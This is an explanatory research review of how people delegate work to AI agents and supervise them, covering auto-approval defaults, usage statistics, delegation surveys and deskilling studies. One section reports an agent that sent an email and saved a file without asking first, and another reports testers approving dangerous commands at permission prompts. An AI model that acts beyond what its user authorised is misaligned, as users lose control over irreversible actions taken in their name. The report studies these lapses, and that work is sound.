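On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In late October it began extending the default to most of its other Claude apps on those plans. Auto mode keeps the classifier's check, unlike the full auto-approve setting that the February study measured.

The change affects how to interpret later records. In February, a session was usually auto-approved because someone had changed a setting, but after August a session may be in auto mode only because someone left the settings alone. So if the share of sessions without manual approval reaches 80 per cent next year, that won't show that trust has doubled.

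Auto mode removes a check for developers who read every permission prompt, unless they switch back, but adds one for developers who had allowed every Python program, because it sets aside rules that broad. The programmer Simon Willison considers auto mode better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but not a complete protection.

Anthropic also says that teams using auto mode complete about 25 per cent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. Those teams chose to adopt it, so they may have been more productive anyway. Comparing people who signed up just before and just after 14 August would give better evidence. The two groups should be similar apart from the default, so a difference in how often they later interrupted the agent or rejected its plans would show how the default affects people's habits.

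### Chats and agents

Anthropic's Economic Index covers a longer period, mostly through ordinary chats with Claude. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) calls a conversation "directive" if the user gives Claude a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. This doesn't measure directing in the sense used here, because the user may have written a careful brief and checked the result elsewhere, or may have done neither.

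The directive share was 27 per cent in the first report, which used data from around the start of 2025, and rose to 39 per cent in August. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it then fell to 32 per cent in November. Anthropic concludes that the long-term trend is still towards handing over more, but that it is slower than the August figure implied. The company suggests that new features, such as memory and file creation, may have encouraged people to work with Claude in more steps.

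Two other explanations are possible. One is a change in who uses chat. Suppose 39 of 100 chat conversations are directive and ten of those move to Claude Code. The directive share of the remaining chats falls to 29 in 90, or 32 per cent, even though nobody has become less directive. This may have happened, but probably on a smaller scale, because computing tasks fell only from about 37 to 34 per cent of chats between August and November, and the move away from directive use appeared across many occupations.

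The other is measurement error. When Appel and colleagues used an older Claude model to reclassify the August conversations, the share they counted as automation, which includes directive use, dropped from 49 to 45 per cent. Changing the classifier lowered the share by as much as the whole fall in automation that Anthropic reports between August and November. The rise over the first eight months appeared with both models and is more reliable.

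Collaborative use then changed little, from 52 per cent of chats in November to 53 per cent in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *experienced claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening*. Anthropic's *Learning curves* (2026) reports that people who had signed up at least six months earlier used chat less directively than newer users and revised their work with Claude more.

This need not conflict with the rise in auto-approval among experienced users of Claude Code, because the same person could let an agent run commands freely and then go through several rounds of changes to the result. The longer-term chat users are also a selected group, since people who got little from Claude may have stopped using it.

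In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic used a classifier to rate how much Claude decided for itself in each product, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork, its agent for office work, for 26 of 31 kinds of output. The average difference was 0.37 points. About two-thirds of that came from people delegating more within the same kind of task, and the rest from differences in what they asked for. Producing a blog post typically took 13 rounds of conversation in chat or Cowork, but a single instruction in Claude Code.

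The gap was still 0.26 points among sessions that used the same mid-range model, Sonnet, so it isn't due only to Claude Code users choosing the most capable models more often. Anthropic infers that the product probably matters more than the model.

The comparison makes the model an unlikely explanation for most of the gap, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the product, because people may choose a product to suit how they want to work. Those who want to hand over a whole article may open Claude Code, while those who want to work on their sentences may open a chat. A single instruction also doesn't always mean little direction, since it can range from "write something about our new office" to two pages of notes with an outline and a list of claims to avoid.

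### Longer jobs and several agents at once

OpenAI's records show people handing over larger jobs. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work. All of them work for OpenAI or did the research as its contractors. They used a model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who made at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1 per cent in December 2025 to 25.6 per cent by May 2026.

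Users were more than twice as likely to request over an hour's work in their first instruction in a Codex conversation as in their fourth. They seem to hand over the main job at the start and then refine it, so a vague first instruction could affect many hours of work before anyone corrects it.

Some people also run several agents at once. During a week in June, about two-thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never had two working at the same time. Among OpenAI's own staff, only 11 per cent ran just one at a time, and 29 per cent had five or more running at some point. Staff at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in a day, equivalent to three agents working nonstop.

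Nobody can watch 71 hours of work in a day, so if these people direct their agents, they must do it mainly through instructions beforehand and checks afterwards. Anthropic's description of experienced users who monitor their agents and step in can therefore apply only partly to the heaviest users. Johnston and colleagues stress that OpenAI's staff aren't typical, since they know the technology well and can use it without limits.

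Turn length is a less reliable sign of autonomy. In Claude Code, the typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 per cent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic saw no sudden jumps when it released new models, and suggests that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to the increase.

Jellyfish's *AI Agent Autonomy* instead found that the longest turns stayed stable under one Claude model and grew longer when the next was released. Jellyfish sells software for tracking engineering teams and used data from its customers. The report also found low human involvement in 9 per cent of shorter turns and 83 per cent of the very longest. But it counts a turn as over whenever a person steps in, so the longest turns are bound to be those in which people did little. Some of the agents were also barely working, including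 one that ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated process to finish.

### Checks outside the session

Ruth checks her weekly sample of twenty invoices in the company's finance system, so the agent's log wouldn't include the check. Software teams have similar checks. At Adobe, one team's agents build and verify web pages in auto mode, and engineers then review the finished pull requests. The session record alone would make that team look more hands-off than it is.

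People do not always check an agent's actions afterwards. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, only 20 per cent of developers logged or audited what their agents did. A review of the finished code might not reveal that an agent had read a confidential file or changed a setting along the way. The June study of Claude Code left out sessions that run without a user present, which make up a substantial share of activity. Later checks matter most in these sessions.

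Checking an agent's work is easier in software than in many other fields, because developers can run the code and test it. Anthropic expects people to move away from step-by-step approval more slowly where checking takes as much expertise as doing the work, as it may in law or medicine. They could instead move away from it just as fast and catch fewer mistakes. Data from programmers can't show which is more likely for a finance team.

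Baumann and colleagues traced how many of the agent's lines developers kept. About 59 per cent survived into the saved code. The share was 65 per cent in vibe coding sessions and 56 per cent in sessions where people wrote some of the code themselves. The higher share could mean that the agents did better work in vibe coding sessions or that the developers checked it less carefully, because lines that nobody read also count as kept.

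## What people say they want to delegate

Usage records show what people let agents do, but not what they want agents to do. Lena's approval log would look the same whether she was happy to leave the invoices to the agent or had no time to read them. Researchers can ask her in a survey, but her answer may not match what she does. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that most studies measure intentions, willingness or self-reported use, and not how far people rely on AI in decisions that matter.

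### Execution, involvement, leadership and authority

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* surveyed 289 adults in the United States between April and July 2026. All of them had used AI, and 88 per cent called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it. Each person read one short scenario from each of nine areas of life, such as travel, personal finance and mental health. For each one, they imagined an AI system that could do the whole task and said how much of it they would want the system to do.

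People chose "the entire amount" in 15 per cent of answers and "none" in 16 per cent, with the rest in between. They were most eager to hand over travel and communication tasks, such as booking flights or drafting messages, and least eager to hand over emotional support. They were divided on personal finance, choosing "the entire amount" in 17 per cent of answers and "none" in 19 per cent.

The researchers argue that "how much automation do you want?" combines four separate choices.

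| Choice | How the researchers measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Execution: how much of the task the AI does | How much people would want it to do | 3.06 out of 5 |
| Involvement: how closely the person takes part | How much collaboration the task would need to succeed | 3.24 out of 5 |
| Leadership: who directs the work | How much people would want the AI to lead a human-AI team | 2.65 out of 5 |
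| Authority: who has the final say | What people wrote about how the AI should do the task | 8.8% of answers kept a review, approval or veto |

After the researchers adjusted for trust and other factors, the survey found no link between wanting the AI to do more of the work and seeing less need to take part. This suggests that execution and involvement are not opposite ends of one scale. People who wanted the AI to lead also tended to want it to do more of the work, but the two preferences were far from identical.

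Ruth's case shows that people can make these choices separately. Her agent does all the matching, but she leads by writing the rules, takes part by handling exceptions and checking a weekly sample, and has the final say. Lena could give the same answers as Ruth about execution and authority, even though she lets the agent lead and takes almost no part.

The evidence on how involved people want to be is weaker than it looks, because they were asked how much collaboration a task would need, not how much they wanted. Someone might want to hand over a tax return completely but still expect the agent to need help.

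The researchers also conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps the important decisions. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Yet people explicitly kept this kind of control in only 8.8 per cent of answers, while in 48 per cent they told the AI to carry out the task or produce the result itself. The 8.8 per cent is probably a minimum, because nobody asked people directly about their right to refuse and many may have taken it for granted. But it doesn't show that most people want to approve an agent's decisions.

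Trust was the strongest predictor of how much people would hand over. Those who expected to save money, or had already used AI for the same task, also wanted to hand over more. People who feared automation would make life less fulfilling wanted to hand over less. Concern about privacy made no clear difference after adjusting for other factors, even though it was high for finance and mental health.

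### Workers' wishes and recorded chats

In WORKBank, a survey that Shao and colleagues at Stanford published in 2025, workers in 104 American occupations rated how much human agency they wanted in 844 tasks from their paid work. The scale runs from H1, where the AI acts alone, through H3, an equal partnership, to H5, where the human has complete control. According to the summary in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, workers most often preferred an equal partnership. On nearly half the tasks, they wanted more human agency than experts considered technically necessary.

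The experts assessed what a task requires, while the workers said what they would like, so that gap doesn't mean the workers misjudged the technology. An accountant may know that an agent can reconcile the accounts alone and still want to do it herself, because she enjoys the work or will have to defend the figures. The expert ratings date from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then, so the gap has probably widened unless workers' wishes have changed too.

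*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, by some of the same researchers, later applied this scale to about 250,000 chats with Claude from April and May 2026. The human led with AI assistance in 72 per cent of conversations, and the AI did most or all of the work in 18 per cent. Equal partnership and complete human control together accounted for about 10 per cent.

These were ordinary chats, in which a user has to ask for each step, rather than sessions with agents. That may be why people seem to keep more control in practice than workers say they want. The classifier's definition of partnership was also demanding, since it required the person and the AI together to outperform either one alone. And a user can lead a conversation by choosing every question, yet still believe every answer without judging it.

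The chats better show what people do when more is at stake. People did use AI for important work, and 56 per cent of the conversations that involved a task concerned something hard to undo, affected outsiders or could do serious damage. But users accepted Claude's output unchanged less often when the stakes were highest, in 13 per cent of conversations compared with 21 per cent of the most trivial ones, and the highest-stakes conversations were nearly twice as long. People seem to respond to higher stakes by working more closely with the AI, at least in chat.

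### Regret after a successful email

People may not realise what they wanted to do themselves until an agent has done it. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) calls this "delegation regret" and defines it as a user's regret that the agent acted beyond what the user would have authorised, even if it made no mistake.

In one study, 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. Each student spent 25 to 30 minutes on five tasks, using invented documents and a test email account, and rated the agent from 1 to 5 after each task.

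| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Most thought the email itself was adequate or good, so Pochampally and colleagues conclude that the students' regret came from the agent exceeding its permission, not from poor output.

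The ratings don't clearly separate those two causes. The email was also the agent's least successful task, and some students may have wanted a preview because they would have changed the text. One said they might have wanted to "include or exclude some particular context", which is a concern about both authority and the email's content.

It is also debatable whether the agent overstepped. The task was to draft and send an email, and this student acknowledged having told the agent to send it. The students seem to have given permission and then wanted to take it back when they saw the agent use it. The agent overstepped more clearly in the scheduling task, when it saved a file that nobody had requested. Eight students were surprised, but the group's wish for the agent to ask first stayed low. The file was saved on their own computer, and it bothered them less than the email they had asked the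 agent to send to someone else.

The researchers suggest that people object most when an action is both irreversible and visible to others. Students were relaxed about the assignment check despite its high stakes, but in that task the agent only identified the right file and left the submission to the student. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differed in too many ways to show which difference mattered.

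The study also didn't ask students to rate their regret. The researchers inferred it mainly from what students wrote when asked about the most confusing or risky part of each task, a question that invites complaints. A larger experiment could randomly vary whether the email contains a mistake and whether the agent asks before sending it. If permission is what matters, students should regret a perfect email sent without asking more than a flawed one they had approved.

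Having an agent ask before it acts may not protect people as well as they expect. Fifteen of the students wanted better previews and 13 wanted stronger confirmation prompts, but Anthropic's testers approved 86 per cent of clearly dangerous commands when a prompt appeared. A student would probably read one email to a professor more carefully than a tester reads a fiftieth command, but might become less careful if the agent asked about every email for a year.

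### Heavier delegators and their job prospects

Most surveys don't record what their respondents do, but Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index linked about 9,700 people's survey answers to their use of Claude. It sampled up to 20 sessions per person from mid-May to early June and measured the share that were "automated", meaning the user gave Claude a task and contributed little beyond requests for changes.

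People with a higher automated share were more optimistic about AI's effect on their work over the next year. This held for all six aspects in the survey: pay, job security, the ability to find a new job, meaning, autonomy and contact with other people. The link was strongest for pay and finding a job. Heavier delegators were also more likely to say that AI had made their skills more valuable. Overall, 68 per cent of respondents said they learned more with AI, and that share was about the same among heavy and light delegators.

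These results don't show that delegating improves anyone's prospects. People who are enthusiastic about AI may both delegate more and expect more from it. Those with secure, well-paid jobs may also feel freer to hand over their work. Anthropic adjusted for how long people had used Claude, as a rough measure of enthusiasm, and the results barely changed. But long-time users can be sceptical and new ones enthusiastic, so the adjustment only partly accounts for enthusiasm.

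The sample is also selective, because it includes only people who use Claude, answered the survey and had at least five sessions in the period. Anyone who delegated a lot, got poor results and gave up is missing. About 30 per cent of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of American workers, and only 12 per cent were women. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the finding that heavy users feel optimistic.

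The result on learning needs particular care because nobody tested what people had learned. An accountant could truthfully report that she learns more with AI because she has learned a lot about using Claude, even while getting worse at reconciling accounts. Anthropic says the answers don't rule out a loss of skill. Measuring someone's habits from as few as five sessions also introduces errors that could hide a small decline in learning among heavy delegators, although a large one should have been visible.

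A high share of automated use doesn't show who defers, either, since Ruth's sessions could count as automated. A better survey would measure whether people direct the tool separately from how they use it. *Governing Delegation to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names human direction and modes of use as separate subjects.

### A coworker without authority

In a global executive survey, 76 per cent of respondents said they saw agentic AI as more like a coworker than a tool. This widely quoted figure comes from *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2025). *MIT Sloan Management Review* and BCG ran the survey in spring 2025 and analysed 2,102 responses from 116 countries. BCG also sponsored the research.

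Other answers in the same survey suggest that this "coworker" has little power:

| | Now | Expected in three years |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts as an assistant | 26% | 61% |
| AI acts as a colleague | 11% | 35% |
| AI works independently of people | 14% | 39% |
| AI has decision-making authority | 10% | 35% |

An executive could, without contradiction, say that an agent resembles a coworker because it carries out several steps and adapts to what it finds, but give it no authority to make decisions. Many respondents were also describing something their organisation didn't have, since only 35 per cent had adopted agentic AI. Even a year later, only 23 per cent of the managers surveyed by Wiles and colleagues said their firm listed agents on its organisation charts.

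The 76 per cent figure is therefore evidence of how executives describe agents, and a poor guide to how much they delegate. Organisations that used agents extensively were more likely to invest in AI that informs a human decision (79 per cent) than in AI that decides and acts alone (54 per cent). But more than half did invest in AI that acts alone, so they were not keeping every decision for people.

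### Can human judgment come first?

Resume Now, a company that helps people write CVs, surveyed 1,006 employed Americans in June 2026. Human Resources Director's *No AI takeover* (2026) reports that 97 per cent said they relied on human judgment before turning to AI for decisions at work, with 74 per cent relying first on their own judgment and 23 per cent going to colleagues or managers. Only 7 per cent said they would rely on AI for an urgent, high-stakes decision.

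But in experiments, people often follow AI. Shaw and Nave's participants accepted 80 per cent of the wrong answers a chatbot gave them, and the analysts in the farm-programme trial chose the agent's preferred option 86 per cent of the time.

Both findings can be true, because people can form their own judgment first and still end up following an AI's. In the trivia tournaments, teams agreed on an answer before they saw what their agents proposed, then often replaced it with an agent's answer. They could truthfully say that human judgment came first. Shaw and Nave's participants usually followed the chatbot when they consulted it, but they answered nearly half the questions on their own.

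People may also think of only some of their choices when they answer. Omar would probably remember deciding whether to pay a supplier in a dispute, and he may well have used his own judgment there. He might not think of the 200 matched invoices he approved that morning as decisions. Similarly, Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of permission prompts.

But some of the 97 per cent are probably mistaken about themselves. The agent in the farm-programme trial gave its view first on most decisions, yet few of the analysts mentioned it when they explained their choices, possibly because they hadn't noticed its influence. People may also play down an influence they have noticed. Almog's remote workers followed AI less when an evaluator could see them doing it. In the survey by Ransbotham and colleagues, only 51 per cent said they let others know when they had used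 AI for their work.

Resume Now also found that 72 per cent of workers said they would follow a coworker over AI if the two disagreed. This result is harder to reconcile with the experiments. Logg and colleagues' participants gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from other people, and the Greek teachers were less likely to correct a harsh mark if they thought AI had given it. One possible reason for the difference is that the advisers in those experiments were strangers. Workers may instead picture a trusted colleague who knows the business, whose advice may deserve more weight than a chatbot's.

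People's self-reports are not always flattering. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* cites a 2025 survey by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues in which knowledge workers with more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. This finding fits the experiments better than the 97 per cent figure does. People may find it easier to admit to putting in less effort than to letting a machine decide.

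Researchers could measure the gap directly by asking people which actions they want to approve and then checking their agents' settings and logs. Anthropic's linked survey shows that this is practical. People may report their wishes accurately and still have settings that don't match them. For example, a developer who wants to approve every deletion may have let the agent run any Python program without realising that such a program can delete files.

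## Studies of skill loss under automation

Directing an agent requires knowledge of the work. Ruth's weekly sample of invoices is useful only if she can recognise a bad match.

Skill also affects whether checking is worthwhile. In the earlier example, Lena stopped checking once the agent's error rate fell below 2.5 per cent. If her skills declined and her checks caught only half as many errors, she would stop once the rate fell below 5 per cent, and would then get even less practice.

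### Lost, never learned or unused

Three people can miss the same bad invoice for different reasons. Omar matched invoices by hand for years but has forgotten how. A trainee who joined after the team began using an AI agent never learned how. Lena could still spot the problem, but she doesn't look at the invoice.

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls Omar's case deskilling and suggests restoring the lost practice as the remedy. The trainee instead needs teaching, and Lena needs a reason to look. The testers who caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session were probably like Lena, since people don't forget within an hour what a dangerous command looks like.

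*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes a measure called the skilling effect:

skilling effect = unaided performance after using AI − unaided performance if the person had never used AI

A negative value suggests deskilling, but it can't distinguish Omar from the trainee. Suppose all three take a test without AI, and try their best:

| | Score at the start | Later score, never having used AI | Later score, after using AI | Change from the start | Skilling effect |
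|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 80 | 80 | 65 | −15 | −15 |
| Trainee | 40 | 70 | 50 | +10 | −20 |
| Lena | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

The trainee has the worst skilling effect even though she improved. To tell the three apart, researchers need a score from before people started using the AI, a comparison group without AI, and a test on which people make an effort.

### The work that automation leaves to people

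Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described skill loss in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate what they can and leave operators the rest, which is mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong, but the operator has had little recent practice. Someone who has only watched for years may overcorrect and make the process oscillate, and then be unable to tell whether the plant or their own handling is at fault.

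Bainbridge argued that knowledge fades too, because people recall what they use often and develop working knowledge of a process only by acting on it and seeing the results. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing now. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator in an emergency doesn't have that time. A manager who hears from an invoice agent only when it gets stuck is in a similar position.

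Early automated plants benefited from operators who had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that later generations would lack those skills. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026), a commentary, makes the same argument about AI, saying that today's gains come mainly from experts who trained before it, while firms hire fewer juniors. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that usage records, like those in which experts succeeded more often with agents, are far better evidence of how people use skills they already have than of how newcomers form them.

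Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they so rarely have to step in. She opposed deliberately raising the computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, since the operators would stop trusting the computer. The same objection applies to planting errors in an AI agent's work to keep reviewers alert, although a company could address it by telling reviewers afterwards which errors it had planted.

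In her paper, she argues from earlier research rather than new measurements. Later evidence from aviation supports only part of her argument. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Casner and colleagues found in 2014 that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. People need those same abilities to direct an agent.

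### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence that AI erodes an existing skill comes from four Polish clinics. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in roughly the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

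| | Colonoscopies | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, system off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, system on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same period. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many diagnostic colonoscopies. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which has the opposite effect. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why doctors had referred more than a third of the patients. Detection also fell most at the clinics with the highest initial rates,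 as it would if luck had inflated those rates. The study had no comparison group of clinics that hadn't introduced AI.

The detection rate with AI, in the last row of the table, is also lower than expected. In earlier randomised trials, AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average. If these doctors' unaided rate had really fallen to 22.4 per cent, their rate with AI should have been about 30 per cent. It was 25.3 per cent, lower than their unaided rate a few months before. One explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Another is that the doctors had become less attentive whether the system was on or off.

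Forgetting is a less likely explanation. Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors this experienced wouldn't change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI, but the doctors' experience also makes it hard to believe that using AI weakened their skills that quickly. The researchers suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI, which would make them more like Lena than Omar.

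A longer study found no decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 journal editorial, describes how Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years, using more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Unaided detection held steady among doctors who had started with low rates and rose among those who had started at 25 per cent or more. Any luck in the second group's high starting rates would have made their later rates fall, so it can't explain their gain. They might have improved without AI, though, and the research team included developers of the AI system.

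These two studies don't establish that experienced doctors lose their skill when they use AI. Budzyń and colleagues called for prospective trials, and *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites one by Pedersen and colleagues (2026) of endoscopists with different levels of experience.

### Programmers who learn less

There is better evidence that people can fail to acquire a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 mostly junior software engineers 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, a Python library none of them knew. They randomly assigned some of the engineers an AI assistant that could write the correct code. All the engineers then took a quiz without AI, which they had known was coming, but the researchers had encouraged them to work as fast as they could.

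The AI group scored 50 per cent on average, about a quarter lower than the other group's 67 per cent. Anthropic, which published the results and sells AI assistants, calls the difference 17 per cent, but it is 17 percentage points. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an agent's work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

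Results varied with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
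| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 33 per cent, while the 12 in the last three averaged 69 per cent, about the same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been stronger or more curious programmers. The highest score also comes from only two people.

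The AI group had learned less rather than lost a skill, since nobody knew Trio beforehand. Shen and Tamkin gave the quiz straight after the task, so the gap might have closed later, but it didn't in a similar experiment with 55 students, *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026). The students who used AI did better on a coding task (89 per cent against 69) but remembered less, both immediately and 48 hours later. The two groups forgot at the same rate, so the AI users had taken in less to begin with. At the later test, 12 of the 29 AI users couldn't recall a single line of code, compared with one of the 26 others.

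In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their files, while others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The agent users met more of the game's requirements but understood their own code much less well. When everyone then had to extend their code without the agent, the agent users did not do clearly better, despite starting with better code.

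With the agent, novices made games as good as experts' but understood them less, so the finished games alone couldn't show which students were able to supervise the next one. Students who accepted changes file by file scored 78 per cent on questions about their code, compared with 62 per cent for those who let edits through automatically. These groups had only seven and six people, and the file-by-file group knew more from the start. Despite that advantage, they scored below the average for chatbot users, which suggests that reviewing code may teach people less about it than writing it does.

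### When AI improves unaided work

AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay. On a test taken without AI, students who had been allowed to use it for the essay task scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. Some students in the AI group broke the test rules, which may account for about a fifth of the gain. A week later the group was still 3.9 points ahead, though this could be due to chance. Across 14 other experiments, Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 58th.

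These results are compatible with Shen and Tamkin's. Most students who used AI asked it to explain things, and both groups studied for about the same time. Only about six students had it do the work, and they wrote much better essays with it but no better ones a week later. Contractor and Reyes also reviewed six experiments that steered randomly chosen people towards using the same AI to learn, for example by making it withhold answers. Unaided scores rose in four of them. These experiments are stronger evidence that the way people use AI matters, because participants didn't choose how to use it.

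Outside the laboratory, students may use AI to finish their homework early. Contractor and Reyes describe a study by Strömberg and colleagues of Chinese secondary pupils, in which AI users who spent as long on homework as other pupils did just as well in exams. The losses were concentrated among those who finished fastest.

Professionals can improve too. In a trial by Autor and colleagues, senior patent lawyers who had used an AI drafting assistant then did better work without AI, but junior ones didn't. The lawyers who gained were already skilled, like Okumura's doctors. This pattern isn't general, since Cruces and colleagues found lasting gains among adults with less education. In a randomised study of about 100 law students, reported in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, those who had used AI to synthesise legal sources then wrote better analyses without it. They may have reasoned better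 or just started from a better synthesis. When all the students later used AI to revise, some of the strongest drafts got worse.

People's own impressions are a poor substitute for such tests. In Contractor and Reyes' study, students without AI thought it would have raised their scores by 25.5 points, more than six times the measured effect. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people over three surveys and reports a loss of skill, but it relies on their confidence in solving and checking problems. Confidence can fall without any loss of skill if people become more realistic about their abilities.

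### Whether supervising an agent teaches people to direct it

Most of these experiments took the AI away and tested what people could do alone, but Ruth will still have her agent tomorrow. She could become slower at matching invoices by hand but better at writing rules, choosing what to check and correcting mistakes.

Small studies suggest that people can learn some of the skills needed to direct AI. In *Prompt Coach* (2026), 15 developers wrote better instructions for an AI after a tutoring session of up to an hour, but the study had no comparison group, so practice with the test might explain the gain. *AgentForge* (2026) surveyed 37 students before and after they practised planning, reviewing and testing alongside agents, but it also had no group that learned the same things another way. Autor and colleagues' trial comes closer to testing whether people learn these skills. Its registration,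 the AEA RCT Registry's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, describes asking junior and expert lawyers to write and criticise drafts, with and without AI, and to do so again three months later.

To settle the question, researchers could recruit new and experienced invoice clerks, test them all, and randomly assign them to one of four ways of working for six months:

| Group | Work | Reason for including it |
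|---|---|---|
| 1 | Match invoices by hand | Shows what people learn by doing the work |
| 2 | Supervise an agent | Shows what supervision alone teaches |
| 3 | Supervise an agent and learn which errors they missed | Tests the effect of feedback |
| 4 | Supervise an agent four days a week and match by hand on the fifth | Tests Bainbridge's remedy |

Everyone would then direct an unfamiliar agent on a related job, such as expense claims, in case the clerks had learned only the old agent's habits. The researchers would plant wrong answers and right answers reached by a bad method, as when a single fruit fly stood for a whole group. They would count false alarms as well as errors caught, and have people who didn't know which group each clerk was in grade the clerks' instructions. A separate test without any agent would show who could still do the matching. The researchers would also tell half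 the clerks in each group that there were errors to find and pay them a bonus for each one they caught. Clerks who did well only with the bonus would have kept the skill but stopped using it.

If group 2 improved on its starting scores and directed the new agent as well as group 1, supervision would be enough to teach directing. If experienced clerks managed this but new ones didn't, supervision would preserve the skill but not create it, and companies would need to keep giving trainees work to do by hand. If only group 3 improved, the skill would depend on feedback about mistakes, which Lena's job doesn't provide.

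The experiment would have to be larger than most so far. If scores varied as much as in Shen and Tamkin's quiz, researchers would need about 85 clerks in each of the four groups for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a ten-point difference. That makes about 340 clerks, or 680 to compare new and experienced clerks separately.

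## What happens in organisations when nobody directs the work

Suppose Ruth leaves her company. Her rules stay in the invoice agent, but her successor doesn't know about the weekly sample and approves every batch unread, as Lena does. IT keeps the agent running and assumes that finance checks its decisions, while finance assumes that IT would notice a fault. Two years later the 2 per cent tolerance still applies to every invoice, and nobody remembers why. The company never decided to stop directing the agent, and its records still include a manager's approval for every payment.

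An experiment would miss cases where nobody directs the work, because researchers give each participant a task and make clear whose it is. Fieldworkers and official investigators can trace a decision through an organisation and find out whether anyone was making it.

### Staff who supervise work they used to do

*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), an MIT study partly funded by Google, covers more than 20 companies in healthcare, retail, manufacturing and finance that were trying out generative AI. Across their projects, people's work shifted from carrying out tasks towards supervising them. For example, field agents at an insurer the study calls Epsilon search manuals and regulations to judge how risky a property is to insure. Epsilon wants an AI tool to do the searching, so that its agents only review what it finds.

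This kind of change can remove checks that nobody had listed as checks. The investment firm MFS used to answer requests from potential clients by asking experts across the business to contribute. It then explored having an AI tool draft the answers from material the firm had already approved. Someone with the right expertise still has to review the draft, but one reviewer rarely knows as much as all the people who used to contribute. For example, an expert writing the paragraph on bond trading would have noticed if last year's version was out of date. Armstrong and Shah discuss the loss of contact between colleagues mainly as a threat to teamwork and learning, but it also means fewer people see the work before it goes out.

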